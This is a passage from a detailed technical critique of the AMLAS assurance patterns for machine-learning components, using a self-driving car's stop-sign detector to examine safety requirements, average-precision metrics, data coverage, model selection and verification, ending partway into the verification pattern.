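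SR1 also depends on how errors in different frames are related. Suppose the car fails to stop if the detector misses a sign in ten frames in a row. If the detector misses 5% of frames and every miss is independent, the chance of it missing any given ten frames in a row is about one in ten trillion. But if the sign is badly faded, the detector may miss it in every frame. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction for a car that misjudges the position of oncoming traffic. It treats errors caused by rain as independent from frame to frame, and errors caused by the reflectance of the other car's surface as persistent.

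The wording of SR1 allows this problem. The 95% could apply to each sign separately, so that the detector must detect every sign most of the time, or to all the frames together, so that it could miss one sign in twenty completely. A system safety engineer who overlooked the difference could set a dangerously weak requirement, which would be accepted into the component's safety case under A1.1 without further argument.

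Hawkins and colleagues provide some protection against this by requiring a detailed safety analysis of the model's outputs. The team must report any new kinds of failure to the people responsible for system safety. Reporting them is sensible because the ML developers are more likely to know that errors persist from frame to frame. But neither of the first two patterns has a box for the analysis, so it would be easy to skip.

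### The safety requirements pattern

The Stage 2 pattern takes the allocated safety requirements and argues that the model satisfies them. It has this structure:

- G2.1: The model, as developed, satisfies the allocated safety requirements
  - S2.1: Argue over the ML safety requirements (context C2.1, artefact [H]; justification J2.1)
    - G2.2: The model satisfies the ML safety requirements (contexts C2.2, the model [V], and C2.3, the data [N], [O] and [P])
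      - S2.2: Argue over the different types of requirement
        - G2.4: The model satisfies the performance requirements (context C2.4)
        - G2.5: The model satisfies the robustness requirements (context C2.5)
    - G2.3: The ML safety requirements are a valid development of the allocated safety requirements (justification J2.2)
      - Sn2.1: Validation results [J]

S2.1 is a refinement strategy. It replaces the allocated requirements with more concrete ones and bases the argument on those. This works only if both sub-goals are true. G2.2 is the satisfaction claim, that the model meets the requirements in [H]. G2.3 is the validity claim, that a model that meets those requirements also meets the ones in [E].

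The team uses J2.1 to explain the difficulties of the translation, such as how a distance on the road relates to pixels in an image. The team should also identify any part of an allocated requirement that the ML safety requirements do not fully cover. Response time is one example, because it depends on the hardware as well as the model and can only be tested properly on the integrated component. Similarly, SR1 and SR2 refer to the planned path, but the detector's model receives only images and has no information about where the car is going. The team should therefore explain in J2.1 which part of the car determines whether a sign is on its path.

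Assurance claim points on the two contexts of G2.2 lead to the data and model learning arguments. Below G2.2, S2.2 separates performance requirements from robustness requirements. The team repeats the branch under G2.4 or G2.5 for each requirement, and each repeated branch continues as a claim in the verification argument. Hawkins and colleagues also allow S2.2 to include other types of requirement, such as interpretability, where these affect safety.

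G2.3 has one solution beneath it, the validation results. Hawkins and colleagues give two common ways to obtain them. Domain experts can review the documents and judge whether the ML safety requirements will deliver safe operation, or engineers can simulate a system that meets those requirements and observe how it behaves. The team explains in J2.2 why its chosen approach is sufficient. G2.3 has much less support than G2.2, even though the data, learning and verification arguments all depend on [H]. If [H] is wrong, those arguments will show only that the model meets the wrong requirements.

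### From three requirements to one score

Paterson and colleagues write two ML safety requirements for the detector. MLR1 requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. MLR2 requires the detector to maintain that score across conditions such as rain and fog.

To instantiate the Stage 2 pattern, the team lists MLR1 and MLR2 in C2.1. G2.4 gets one branch, for MLR1, and G2.5 gets one, for MLR2. G2.3 becomes the claim that MLR1 and MLR2 are a valid development of SR1, SR2 and SR3.

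Mean average precision is a standard score for object detectors. Paterson and colleagues take its definition from Henderson and Ferrari (2016), in *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision*. The calculation works as follows:

1. Compare each box that the detector draws with the true box around the object. Their overlap score, called intersection over union, is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In one widely used benchmark, a detection counts as correct only if this score is above 50%. Only one detection can count for each object.
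2. Rank the detections by the detector's confidence in them.
3. Go down the ranking and, at each point, calculate precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of all the real objects found so far).
4. Plot precision against recall, fill in any dips in the curve, and measure the area under it. This is the average precision for one class of object.
5. Take the mean over all the classes. Here stop signs are the only class, so the mean is just the average precision for stop signs.

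Paterson and colleagues choose this score because it incorporates recall, precision and location, which correspond roughly to SR1, SR2 and SR3. They say the right limit is one that gives an acceptable trade-off between the three. But a detector could then make up for poor performance on one requirement with good performance on another, which the safety requirements do not allow.

For example, suppose two detectors are tested on 1,000 frames, of which 500 contain one stop sign within 80 metres and 500 contain none. Detector A finds 460 of the signs and raises no false alarms, but produces no detection for the other 40. Detector B finds 480 signs but also reports a sign in 20 of the empty frames. When B's detections are ranked by confidence, there is one false detection after every 24 correct ones.

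| | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signs found | 92% | 96% |
| False alarms in empty frames | 0% | 4% |
| Average precision | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| MLR1 (at least 0.90) | Meets | Meets |
| SR1 (95% of frames) | Fails | Meets |
| SR2 (under 1% per frame) | Meets | Fails |

Detector A's precision is 1 until recall reaches 0.92, where its detections run out. The area under the curve is therefore 0.92, which meets MLR1. Henderson and Ferrari also describe an older method that samples the curve at 11 levels of recall, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Detector A has a precision of 1 at the first ten levels and 0 at the last, so it scores 10/11, or 0.91, and still passes. Lowering the confidence needed to report a sign would not help it reach 95%, because it has no more detections.

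Adjusting the threshold would not fix Detector B either. To get below 1%, it could keep at most four of its false alarms, and it would then find only about a quarter of the signs. Its result on MLR1 also depends on the method of calculation, which MLR1 does not specify. The older method gives it 0.88, which is a fail.

Raising the limit in MLR1 would solve only part of the problem. Precision is never more than 1, so the area under the curve cannot exceed the detector's highest recall. A limit of 0.95 would therefore rule out detector A. But average precision covers every confidence threshold, while a car uses a particular one, and the detector's recall at that threshold could still be below 0.95.

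False alarms are even harder to control through this score, because it depends on how many empty frames are in the test set. If the 500 signs came with 49,500 empty frames instead of 500, detector B would raise about 1,980 false alarms at the same 4% rate, and its average precision would fall to about 0.2. No single limit on average precision therefore corresponds to a fixed rate of false alarms per frame.

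Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *One Metric to Measure them All*, criticise average precision on similar grounds. They give three sets of detections for the same image that have identical scores but very different faults. MLR1 also goes against two pieces of advice in AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues say that requirements should concern the outputs that matter for safety and not just use generic performance measures, and that relying too much on a single measure tends to produce systems that pass their tests but behave in unintended ways.

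### Overlap and distance

SR3 is in metres, while the overlap score compares areas in an image. To address this difference, Paterson and colleagues propose calculating distances from the development images and showing that an overlap score that violates the limit on mean average precision also violates SR3. Only a whole set of detections can violate that limit, so they probably mean an overlap score too low to count as a correct detection.

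This check is the wrong way round. The safety argument needs to show that a detection with a good overlap score is close enough to the sign's true position, but the check would show that a detection with a bad score is too far away. Similarly, showing that everyone who fails a driving test is a bad driver would not show that everyone who passes is a good one.

Suppose that a sign 0.75 metres wide appears 15 pixels wide at a distance of 50 metres, and that the car estimates distance from a sign's apparent size. The detector draws a 13-by-13-pixel box inside the true 15-by-15-pixel box. The overlap score is 169/225, or 0.75, well above 50%. But the car would estimate the sign's distance as nearly 58 metres, an error of almost 8 metres.

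The proposed check would also fail in this example. If the detector drew a box of the right size 10 pixels too far to one side, the overlap score would be only 0.2, although the position would be wrong by just half a metre. This failure does not harm safety, because it only means the overlap test sometimes rejects detections that SR3 would accept.

Another weakness of average precision, as Oksuz and colleagues point out, is that it treats all detections above the overlap threshold equally, so a box that barely passes counts as much as a perfect one. A stricter threshold would help, but perhaps not enough. At 50 metres, an error of 1.2 metres in distance corresponds to about a third of a pixel in the width of the box. A team that did this calculation would probably conclude that the car needs some other way to locate signs, such as a map, and would have to go back to the system safety engineers.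 Work on G2.3 should produce discoveries like this.

### Robustness

MLR2 applies the limit in MLR1 to six features of the environment:

| Feature | Range |
| --- | --- |
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Sign obscured | None, 10%, 50% |
| Sign damage | None, minor, severe |

Paterson and colleagues would choose these features and ranges with domain experts, and they say the team must justify the choice in the safety argument. For example, the team would need to justify leaving snow out of the table and using the label "high" for rain, which could mean different things to the people collecting the data and the people testing the model.

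MLR2 could also mean several things. The team could vary one feature at a time and require a score of 0.90 at each level. It could require 0.90 for every combination of levels, of which there are 1,728 (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3), although some may be impossible in practice. Or it could calculate one score over a test set that includes all the conditions. A detector that fails in thick fog might then still pass if few of the frames are foggy. The pattern does not show which meaning is intended, because MLR2 is one robustness requirement and gets one branch under G2.5. Writing a separate requirement for each feature would give six branches and make a failure in fog easier to see.

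Whichever reading the team chooses, MLR2 uses the same score as MLR1 and has the same faults. A detector that never finds more than 92% of signs could meet MLR2 in every condition.

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) treats robustness differently. It divides the operating environment into smaller parts, such as a road in sun and the same road in rain, and attaches a set of performance requirements to one or more of these parts. Together the parts must cover everything in the environment that affects the model. This division shows where each threshold applies and lets the thresholds vary.

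### What an adequate argument for G2.3 would contain

York's researchers acknowledge that AMLAS gives teams limited help with this step. Shahbeigi and Hawkins say that neither AMLAS nor SACE has detailed guidance on writing ML safety requirements, assessing them, or showing that they trace back to higher-level requirements. Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise metrics as an open question.

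For the stop-sign detector, the easiest improvement is to translate less. SR1 and SR2 are already in terms that engineers can measure on a model, and when Paterson and colleagues later choose between candidate models, they compare them on SR1 and SR2 directly. The team could keep these two requirements almost unchanged and translate only SR3:

| Safety requirement | Requirement on the model | What the team still has to show |
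| --- | --- | --- |
| SR1 | At the car's confidence threshold, the model finds the sign in at least 95% of frames with a stop sign within 80 metres | Misses do not cluster on particular signs, and the test frames represent real approaches to stop signs |
| SR2 | At the same threshold, the model reports a stop sign in fewer than 1% of frames without one | The empty frames represent the roads the car will use, including objects that resemble stop signs |
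| SR3 | The edges of each box are within a stated number of pixels of the true edges | Any box within that limit gives a position within 1.2 metres, with the car's own camera and method of calculating distance |

The arguments in the last column correctly go from the requirement on the model to the safety requirement. They also depend on facts about the car, such as its camera, that a general score for detectors cannot reflect.

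Imrie and colleagues go further and do no translation at all. Their example is a vehicle whose controller learns by trial and error to reach a destination without running out of energy, staying too long in unsafe zones or hitting an obstacle. The controller has complete control of the vehicle, so they use the vehicle's safety requirements unchanged for the model. This makes G2.3 almost trivially true, but the argument then depends more on A1.1, because any mistake in the original wording is carried into the model's requirements. For example, they require that the vehicle will not hit the obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1". They presumably mean that the probability of a collision must stay below 0.1, but the sentence could also mean that the vehicle avoids a collision only 10% of the time. Comparing the two sets of requirements would not reveal the problem, since both contain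 the same sentence.

The stop-sign team also has to connect errors in single frames with what happens on the road. Salay and colleagues offer a template for this, motivated partly by the lack of detail on the step in York's earlier patterns. For each hazard, they multiply three probabilities:

P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(misperception, given the scenario) × P(crash, given both)

In this case the scenario might be a car approaching a stop sign with other traffic crossing, and the misperception would be a run of missed frames long enough to keep the car from braking in time. The team must show that it has identified every error pattern that could cause a crash in that scenario. It then adds up the results for all the hazards, with an allowance for any it failed to identify.

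The template also breaks down the probability of misperception by condition. Suppose 2% of approaches to stop signs happen in thick fog, and the detector misses the sign for too long in 1% of those approaches and 0.01% of all others. The overall probability is 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.0001, or about 3 in 10,000, and fog accounts for two thirds of it. The team can see from this breakdown where a stricter requirement would do most good, which they couldn't see from a uniform limit like the one in MLR2.

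Salay and colleagues end with metrics that count only dangerous errors, such as failing to detect a vehicle within 20 metres. This takes a lot of extra analysis. The team has to estimate how often each scenario and condition occurs and work out how single-frame errors combine, which may differ between conditions.

Shahbeigi and colleagues apply a similar approach to a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a motorway. They begin with a failure probability of less than 10⁻⁸ per hour for the whole system. From this they derive a limit on the perception function, which may not misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. For the model they set separate minimums for accuracy (0.889), recall (0.910) and precision (0.995), and a limit on location error. A table links each requirement to the one above it and to the paragraph that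 justifies the link. This set of requirements is much closer to what G2.3 needs than a single score, and the limit on consecutive frames directly addresses persistent errors.

The links still need checking, which a reviewer can do because the reasoning is written out. Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate that accuracy must be at least 0.973 when errors persist from frame to frame, then relax this to 0.889 because of safeguards elsewhere in the system and the results of offline validation. The relaxed figure allows about four times as many errors, and they do not show how much the safeguards contribute. Their location requirement limits the mean squared error to 0.66 metres, but a squared error should be in square metres. If the limit is 0.66 square metres, the typical error could be about 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres they started with.

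A team could record this reasoning in the validation results, [J], or add sub-goals under G2.3, one for each safety requirement. Sub-goals would make a weak step in the reasoning easier to find, although the AMLAS Tool's locked structure does not allow them. In either case, the validation should include a serious attempt to find a model that meets [H] but breaks [E]. Reviewers can look for one on paper, as with detector A. In a simulation, engineers should use an imaginary detector that only just meets the requirements, and arrange its errors as badly as the requirements allow. For MLR1, one such detector would miss 8% of frames, all showing the same few signs, and the simulated car would drive straight past those signs.

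## The data and model learning patterns

The Stage 3 pattern covers the data a team collects for its model, and the Stage 4 pattern covers the training. Both are side arguments attached to G2.2, the claim that the model satisfies its ML safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues work through both stages for the stop-sign detector. In some cases they change a data requirement or leave it unmet. Much of their learning argument depends on a log that the developers write themselves.

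### The data pattern

The Stage 3 pattern has this structure:

- G3.1: The data used to develop and verify the model is sufficient (contexts: the three data sets [N], [O] and [P])
  - S3.1: Argue over the requirements for the data (context: the data requirements [L])
    - G3.2: The data requirements are sufficient to make it possible to develop a model that satisfies the ML safety requirements
      - Sn3.1: Data requirements justification report [M]
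    - G3.3: The data satisfies the data requirements (context: the data generation log [Q])
      - S3.2: Argue over the types of data requirement (justification J3.1)
        - G3.4: The data meets the relevance requirements
        - G3.5: The data meets the completeness requirements
        - G3.6: The data meets the accuracy requirements
        - G3.7: The data meets the balance requirements

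Each of the last four goals has its own solution, which cites the relevant part of the validation results [S]. The 2025 diagram mislabels G3.2, G3.3 and J3.1 as G2.2, G2.3 and J2.2, which are labels from the Stage 2 pattern.

The developers train and tune models on the development data, [N], and check the candidates on the internal test data, [O]. The verification data, [P], which the developers never see, is for a separate check. How a team divides its images can affect the results. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg and colleagues, 2022) presents an AMLAS safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. The team kept frames from the same video together when they divided their development data into training and validation parts. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a model trained on one and tested on the next could do well just by memorising the first.

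G3.1 covers all three data sets, and Hawkins and colleagues say all three should meet the data requirements. But Paterson and colleagues say that verification data need not be balanced or complete, because it should contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases. If the team applied a balance requirement to the verification data [P], G3.7 would be false even though the data suited its purpose. The team should therefore state in [L] which data sets each requirement applies to.

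G3.2 is only the claim that a suitable model is possible. Hawkins and colleagues point out that data alone cannot guarantee one. A model passing its tests does not prove G3.2, because the same data requirements also shape the tests. If the requirements leave out snow, all three data sets may leave it out, and a model trained without examples of snow can still pass. The evidence in [M] therefore has to come from examining the requirements themselves, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest expert review and statistical analysis.

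The four properties under G3.3 come from a survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*. Relevant data matches the system and the place where it will operate. Complete data covers the range of conditions there, including suitable combinations of them. Accurate data has correct labels and measurements. Balance concerns the distribution within the data set, such as the number of images of each sign, so a team can check it from the data set alone.

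In J3.1, the team explains why these types of requirement are enough. The explanation should probably mention quantity, because none of the four properties determines how much data the team needs. For example, a data set can be perfectly balanced with only one image of each sign.

### Five data requirements and their answers

Paterson and colleagues write five data requirements for the detector and suggest what a team might say in support of each:

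| Requirement | Goal | Suggested answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DR1: Images are sufficiently representative of those from the car's own camera | G3.4, relevance | The car will have a different camera, but with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| DR2: All road signs in the images are signs found on UK roads | G3.4, relevance | The images come from Germany, so the team must find and remove those with irrelevant signs |
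| DR3: Each box drawn by a labeller contains the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it | G3.6, accuracy | The team trained the labellers and checked a random sample of boxes |
| DR4: There are equal numbers of samples for every sign in the Highway Code | G3.7, balance | The team merged rare wildlife signs into one class and discarded some speed limit signs |
| DR5: There are samples for each viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 | G3.5, completeness | The team counted the images for each condition and added synthetic images of heavy rain |

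The team instantiates the pattern by putting DR1 to DR5 in [L] and the answers in [S]. This fills every box, but the answers still have to be good enough.

The answer on DR1 could be right, but it doesn't establish that the requirement is met, because two cameras with the same resolution can produce different images. Suppose both produce images 1,920 pixels wide, but one has a 60-degree field of view and the other has a 90-degree one. A stop sign 0.75 metres wide and 50 metres away would be about 25 pixels wide in the first camera's images and about 14 in the second's. Mounting height, exposure and colour could also differ. Borg and colleagues have a separate requirement that the camera position in the data represents the position on the car, which DR1 leaves implicit.

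Hawkins and colleagues allow data from a system that is close to the intended one, provided the team justifies this in the data generation log. For the detector, the team could fix both cameras to one car, drive it past signs, and compare how often the model detects them with each camera. If the results were similar, DR1 could stay as written.

DR2 covers signs, not roads, so a data set with no UK roads can meet it. The German images would meet DR2 as worded once the team has removed the irrelevant signs, which Paterson and colleagues describe as still to be done. However, they would give little support to G3.4. Ashmore and colleagues use a data set of only German road signs as their example of data that is not relevant to UK roads, and Paterson is an author of both papers.

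The problem is smaller for stop signs than that example suggests, because both countries use a red octagon with the word "STOP". The surroundings still differ, since Germans drive on the right and the signs usually stand on the other side of the road. German images also can't show how often the detector would mistake a British shopfront or advertisement for a stop sign, which affects SR2. Removing images doesn't solve either problem.

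Hawkins and colleagues discuss a similar case, a UK medical system built with data from US hospitals. They want its developers to explain how patients, policies and equipment differ between the two countries and what effect this has. The stop-sign team could explain the differences between German and UK roads in the same way. It could also keep the German images for training and collect UK images for testing, which would measure the effect directly.

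Merging sign classes to meet DR4 changes the requirement, which calls for equal numbers of images of every sign in the Highway Code. Suppose the team has 1,000 images of most signs, but only 500 of the sign for deer, 300 for wild ponies, 150 for wildfowl and 50 for toads. Merging these four gives a class of 1,000, which looks balanced. But the team still has only 50 images of the toad sign, and the detector can no longer tell the four signs apart.

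This may well be harmless, since a car can respond to all four by slowing down and watching the road. But the team should then change DR4 to refer to the new classes and explain the change in [M]. Otherwise [S] will contain evidence for a different requirement from the one in [L]. Hawkins and colleagues also permit a more direct solution, which is to keep the rare classes, record the imbalance and justify it.

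In the answer on DR3, Paterson and colleagues say that the labellers learned to label partly hidden vehicles, which is an obvious slip because the requirement is about stop signs. They also give no figures for the random check of the labels. If a team checked 300 randomly chosen boxes and found no errors, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its boxes were wrong. Without the sample size, readers can't tell how much confidence the check supports.

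DR3 is too weak, because a box around the entire image would contain the whole sign. Borg and colleagues add that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. Even this may be too loose for the stop-sign detector. If the car estimates distance from a sign's apparent size, a box 10% too wide would make a sign 50 metres away seem about 45 metres away, and SR3 allows an error of only 1.2 metres.

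### Levels and combinations

DR5 requires data for each viable combination of the six conditions in MLR2. The conditions have 21 levels in total (4 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3), which make 1,728 combinations.

To check DR5, Paterson and colleagues use a table with a row for each image and a column for each level, with ticks for the levels that apply. Their analysis of how the features are distributed shows too few images with high levels of rain. A check of this kind covers the 21 levels separately, which is much easier than covering their combinations. Four images would be enough to include every level:

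| Image | Rain | Fog | Glare angle | Ambient light | Sign obscured | Sign damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | None | None | Normal | None | None |
| 2 | Low | Low | 0 | Bright | 10% | Minor |
| 3 | Medium | Medium | 30 | Dark | 50% | Severe |
| 4 | High | High | 60 | Normal | None | None |

These images include 4 of the 1,728 combinations, or about 0.2%. None shows fog without rain, or a badly damaged sign in clear weather. Each row of the table already records a combination, so for a better check the team should count the different rows as well as the ticks in each column.

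Even 1,728 combinations may be too few, because Paterson and colleagues want the conditions to be present for every class of sign. A detector with 43 classes would then need 74,304. Hawkins and colleagues also use 43 classes in their example, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obscuration, which makes 16,856 combinations. They expect validation to find specific gaps, such as no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. They accept that most practical systems cannot cover everything, but they want the team to identify what is missing and explain why this is not a problem, and the 2025 example does neither.

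The word "viable" in DR5 also needs a definition, because without one the team could use it to excuse any gap. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict definition for aircraft collision avoidance. They remove a combination only if it is provably impossible or not critical to safety, and keep it if they are unsure. Every remaining combination needs at least one data point, and their method lists those that have none.

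When the team applies this rule to the stop-sign detector, the number of combinations it can remove depends on how it defines "glare". If "glare" means only glare from the sun, it cannot occur in the dark, so the team can remove 432 combinations (4 × 4 × 3 × 1 × 3 × 3), a quarter of the total. If "glare" includes glare from headlights, the team must keep all 432.

A team that cannot cover every combination could aim to cover every pair of levels instead. The six conditions have 183 pairs, and the four images above include 57 of them. Covering every pair takes far fewer samples than covering every combination, because each sample includes many pairs. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with 34 valid combinations in which nine tests cover every valid pair.

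*TestifAI* (2026) explains that covering pairs of conditions has the drawback of leaving the other conditions unconstrained. The method assumes that most failures involve only a few conditions at a time. Stop signs may be an exception, since Paterson and colleagues themselves identify the combination of fog, low light and a partly hidden sign as a difficult case. A data set could include every pair of these conditions without ever including all three together.

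Teams can also miscount how many test scenarios they need. For their system tests, Borg and colleagues reduced 2,430 combinations to 25 scenarios, which they say cover every pair of values. But their six pedestrian appearances and five walking directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario can include only one of these. Unless the team ruled some pairs out first, 25 scenarios are too few. The pedestrian moves straight towards the car in only one scenario, and there the car hit the pedestrian at almost full speed.

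Counting images for each level does help answer a different question, whether each condition appears as often as it should. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate check because European aviation guidance calls for both. The check requires a target distribution, such as how often it rains on UK roads. Paterson and colleagues give no target, so it is unclear how many rainy images would have been enough.

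One of the measures that Stefani and colleagues use is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the data matches the target exactly:

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

P(x) is the target share of level x, and Q(x) is its share in the data. Suppose the target for no, low, medium and high rain is 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and the data has 80%, 12%, 7% and 1%. The divergence is about 0.06, which Stefani and colleagues would call "good", although high rain has only a fifth of its target share. A single score for all the levels can hide a serious shortage at one of them, so a team should also check each dangerous level separately.

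Stefani and colleagues recommend checking the distribution before the combinations, because correcting the distribution changes which combinations are present. The same applies to DR4. If the team discards surplus images of speed limit signs after checking DR5, it may lose its only images of those signs in fog.

If the team adds synthetic rain only to daytime images, the total for heavy rain will look sufficient, but the dataset will still have no images of heavy rain at night. The new images also have to meet DR1. Real rain leaves drops on the lens and reflections on the road, which simple image editing may not reproduce. Hawkins and colleagues require a justification that simulated conditions reflect reality well enough, and Ashmore and colleagues list how to show this as an open problem.

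### Gaps in the requirements themselves

Even if the data fully met DR1 to DR5, G3.2 would remain in doubt. SR1 covers signs up to 80 metres away, but none of the five requirements mentions distance. SR2 limits false alarms in frames without a stop sign, but none of the five explicitly requires images without signs. A team could interpret "sufficiently representative" in DR1 as covering both, but a reviewer would then have nothing specific to check.

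Borg and colleagues cover both points by requiring the data to include pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres and negative as well as positive examples. They also include a table that matches each data requirement to the ML safety requirements it helps to satisfy. A similar table in [M] would show the stop-sign team where a data requirement is missing, through an empty row or a poor match.

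### The learning pattern

The Stage 4 pattern starts from the claim that the team developed the model well enough:

- G4.1: The development of the model is sufficient (context: the model [V])
  - S4.1: Argue over the development, within the constraints of the target system (context C4.2: constraints such as performance, cost and resources)
    - G4.2: The selected model satisfies the ML safety requirements on the internal test data (context: [O]; justification J4.1)
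      - Sn4.1: Internal test results [X]
    - G4.3: The development approach is sufficient
      - G4.5: The type of model is appropriate for meeting the ML safety requirements
      - G4.6: The model parameters are appropriate for meeting them
      - G4.7: The development process is appropriate for meeting them

The numbering skips G4.4. G4.5, G4.6 and G4.7 each have a solution, and all three solutions cite the model development log, [U].

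G4.2 is about results and G4.3 is about method. G4.3 is useful even when a model passes its internal tests, because those tests cover a limited number of images and a careless method makes it more likely that the model has faults they don't reveal. Hawkins and colleagues compare this with conventional software, where assurance covers the development process as well as the test results.

**The type of model.** For G4.5, Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, because others have used it successfully for self-driving. They record this in the log, along with YOLO's known benefits and problems. Borg and colleagues also chose a version of YOLO. They relied on its developer's published figures for speed and accuracy, then checked in their own simulator that it was feasible.

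Training from scratch takes a lot of resources, so Paterson and colleagues suggest adapting a network from an autonomous truck through transfer learning. This choice is relevant to G4.6 because a network's weights are its learned parameters. Hawkins and colleagues describe G4.6 in terms of tuning, so it should also cover settings such as the confidence threshold. The rationale for transfer learning is a belief that trucks and cars encounter similar driving scenes, so the truck network's weights should be close to the ones the car needs.

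Ashmore and colleagues advise caution because it is hard to define when two contexts are similar enough, and because transfer learning can carry faults from the old model into the new one. For example, a truck's camera is probably higher, so the network may have learned to expect signs in a different part of the image.

Transfer learning also exposes a gap between the two patterns. The truck's training images influenced the final model, but the data argument doesn't cover them because they are not part of [N], [O] or [P]. G3.1 could be true even if many of these images were labelled wrongly. They could also include some of the images in [O], perhaps because both teams used the same public data set, which would inflate the internal test results. The team should describe the truck data in its log and check it for overlap with its own test data.

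For G4.7, which covers the training techniques, Paterson and colleagues mention image mix-up, which blends training images together, and learning rate schedulers, which adjust the size of the training steps during training. The log records why the team chose each technique and how much performance improved. If the team uses a new combination of techniques, Paterson and colleagues want the team to show that they still work together.

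**The choice among candidates.** Training involves chance, so repeating it produces a different model each time. The team trains many models and tests them on [O]. From those that satisfy SR1 and SR2, it selects one that is "Pareto optimal", meaning that no other candidate is better on one requirement without being worse on the other. Suppose three candidates pass:

| Candidate | Signs missed (SR1 allows 5%) | False alarms per frame (SR2 allows under 1%) |
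| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 0.5% |

Candidate 3 is ruled out because candidate 1 is better on both measures. Candidates 1 and 2 are both Pareto optimal, so the rule doesn't determine which to choose. At 30 frames per second, candidate 2 would raise about 11 false alarms a minute and candidate 1 about 5. Candidate 2 misses fewer signs, but whether that justifies the extra false alarms depends on how the car responds to a single missed or false detection, as Paterson and colleagues recognise. The comparison also leaves out SR3 and robustness, so the selected model could be the worst of the three in fog.

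Choosing from many candidates also makes the test results less reliable. Suppose every model the team trains really misses 6% of signs and so fails SR1. In a test with 1,000 signs, about one model in ten would miss 50 or fewer by luck and pass. If the team trained 20 such models and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is nearly 90%. Models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but a narrow pass is still weaker evidence that a model meets SR1 when the team has tried more candidates.

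The team should address this in J4.1, where it justifies treating the internal test results as evidence that the model meets its requirements. The justification should include how many candidate models the team tested, by what margin the chosen one passed, and how many different signs were in the test. A thousand frames showing only 50 different signs are much weaker evidence than a thousand frames that each show a different sign.

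### What a development log can establish

The log predates AMLAS. Developers often varied their models by hand and kept no systematic record. Picardi and colleagues considered this unacceptable for safety-related systems and introduced the log in 2020. It was meant to document each change and the reason for it, so that new team members could learn from failed experiments. For safety, the log provided evidence that the team had acted on problems it found, for example by changing the training to stop a model from memorising its data.

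A log is good evidence for that kind of claim because it can show that the team considered a problem, and what it did, when, and why. But G4.5 to G4.7 are claims that the team's choices were appropriate, and a log can contain a clear reason for a bad choice. Picardi and colleagues' own example of a model argument drew on more than a log. It cited a model performance report and had separate claims about performance and robustness, including one that the team had identified real-world situations in which the model was not robust.

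Borg and colleagues set their detector's confidence threshold at 0.448 because this kept false detections on the development data to 0.1 per 100 images, the limit in their requirements. Their model log entry therefore has a number, a reason and a link to a requirement. But on the internal test data, the detector alone produced 0.42 false detections per 100 images, about four times the limit. Most came from cones and spheres, and the development data contained cylinders but neither of those shapes. The system met the requirement only with a second model that rejects unfamiliar objects.

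Some important choices may be missing from the log because nobody consciously made them. YOLOv5, which Borg and colleagues used, picks the best model with a default formula that gives a 10% weight to average precision at an overlap threshold of 50%, and a 90% weight to the mean over ten thresholds from 50% to 95%. They noticed this and replaced the formula with the first measure alone, which is easier to interpret. A stop-sign team that kept the default would choose its models by average precision, even though a model can score well on that and still fail SR1 or SR2.

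Comparative evidence would give the word "appropriate" more substance:

| Claim | Reason in the log | A comparison that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G4.5, type of model | Others have used YOLO for self-driving | Train YOLO and another detector on the same data, then compare them on SR1 and SR2 |
| G4.6, parameters | Cars and trucks encounter similar scenes | Train once from the truck's weights and once from scratch, then compare where each model fails |
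| G4.7, process | Each technique improved performance | Train with neither technique, with each one alone, and with both |

A team using AMLAS can put these results in its log, and the improvements it records from each training technique are already a kind of comparison. But the pattern doesn't require a comparison, so a log with only the middle column would fill the same three boxes.

Small differences between detectors may be due to chance. Suppose that out of 1,000 signs, YOLO misses 40 and another detector misses 46. Of the 30 signs that only one of them detects, YOLO detects 18 and the other detects 12. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur more than a third of the time, so the test would not show that YOLO is better. Each version also needs several training runs, since two runs of the same version can differ. Testing the two techniques in the last row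 with five runs of each version would take 20 runs.

G4.5 requires only that YOLO be appropriate for meeting the requirements, so the team does not have to prove that it is the best detector available. But where the ALARP principle applies, meeting the requirements may not be enough. If another detector missed half as many signs and ran on the same hardware, the team would find it hard to defend YOLO on the grounds that other people had used it.

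## The verification pattern

In Stage 5, the team checks the model with data that its developers have never seen and, where possible, with mathematical proof. The team fills in one copy of the pattern for each ML safety requirement. The stop-sign detector therefore needs one copy for MLR1, the limit on mean average precision, and one for MLR2, which applies that limit in fog and other difficult conditions.

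### The claims in the pattern

The 2025 pattern has this structure:

- G5.1: The model satisfies {the ML safety requirement}
  - G5.2: The verification of the model is independent of its development
    - Sn5.1: Verification data justification [AA]
  - S5.1: Argue over the verification approach (justification J5.1)
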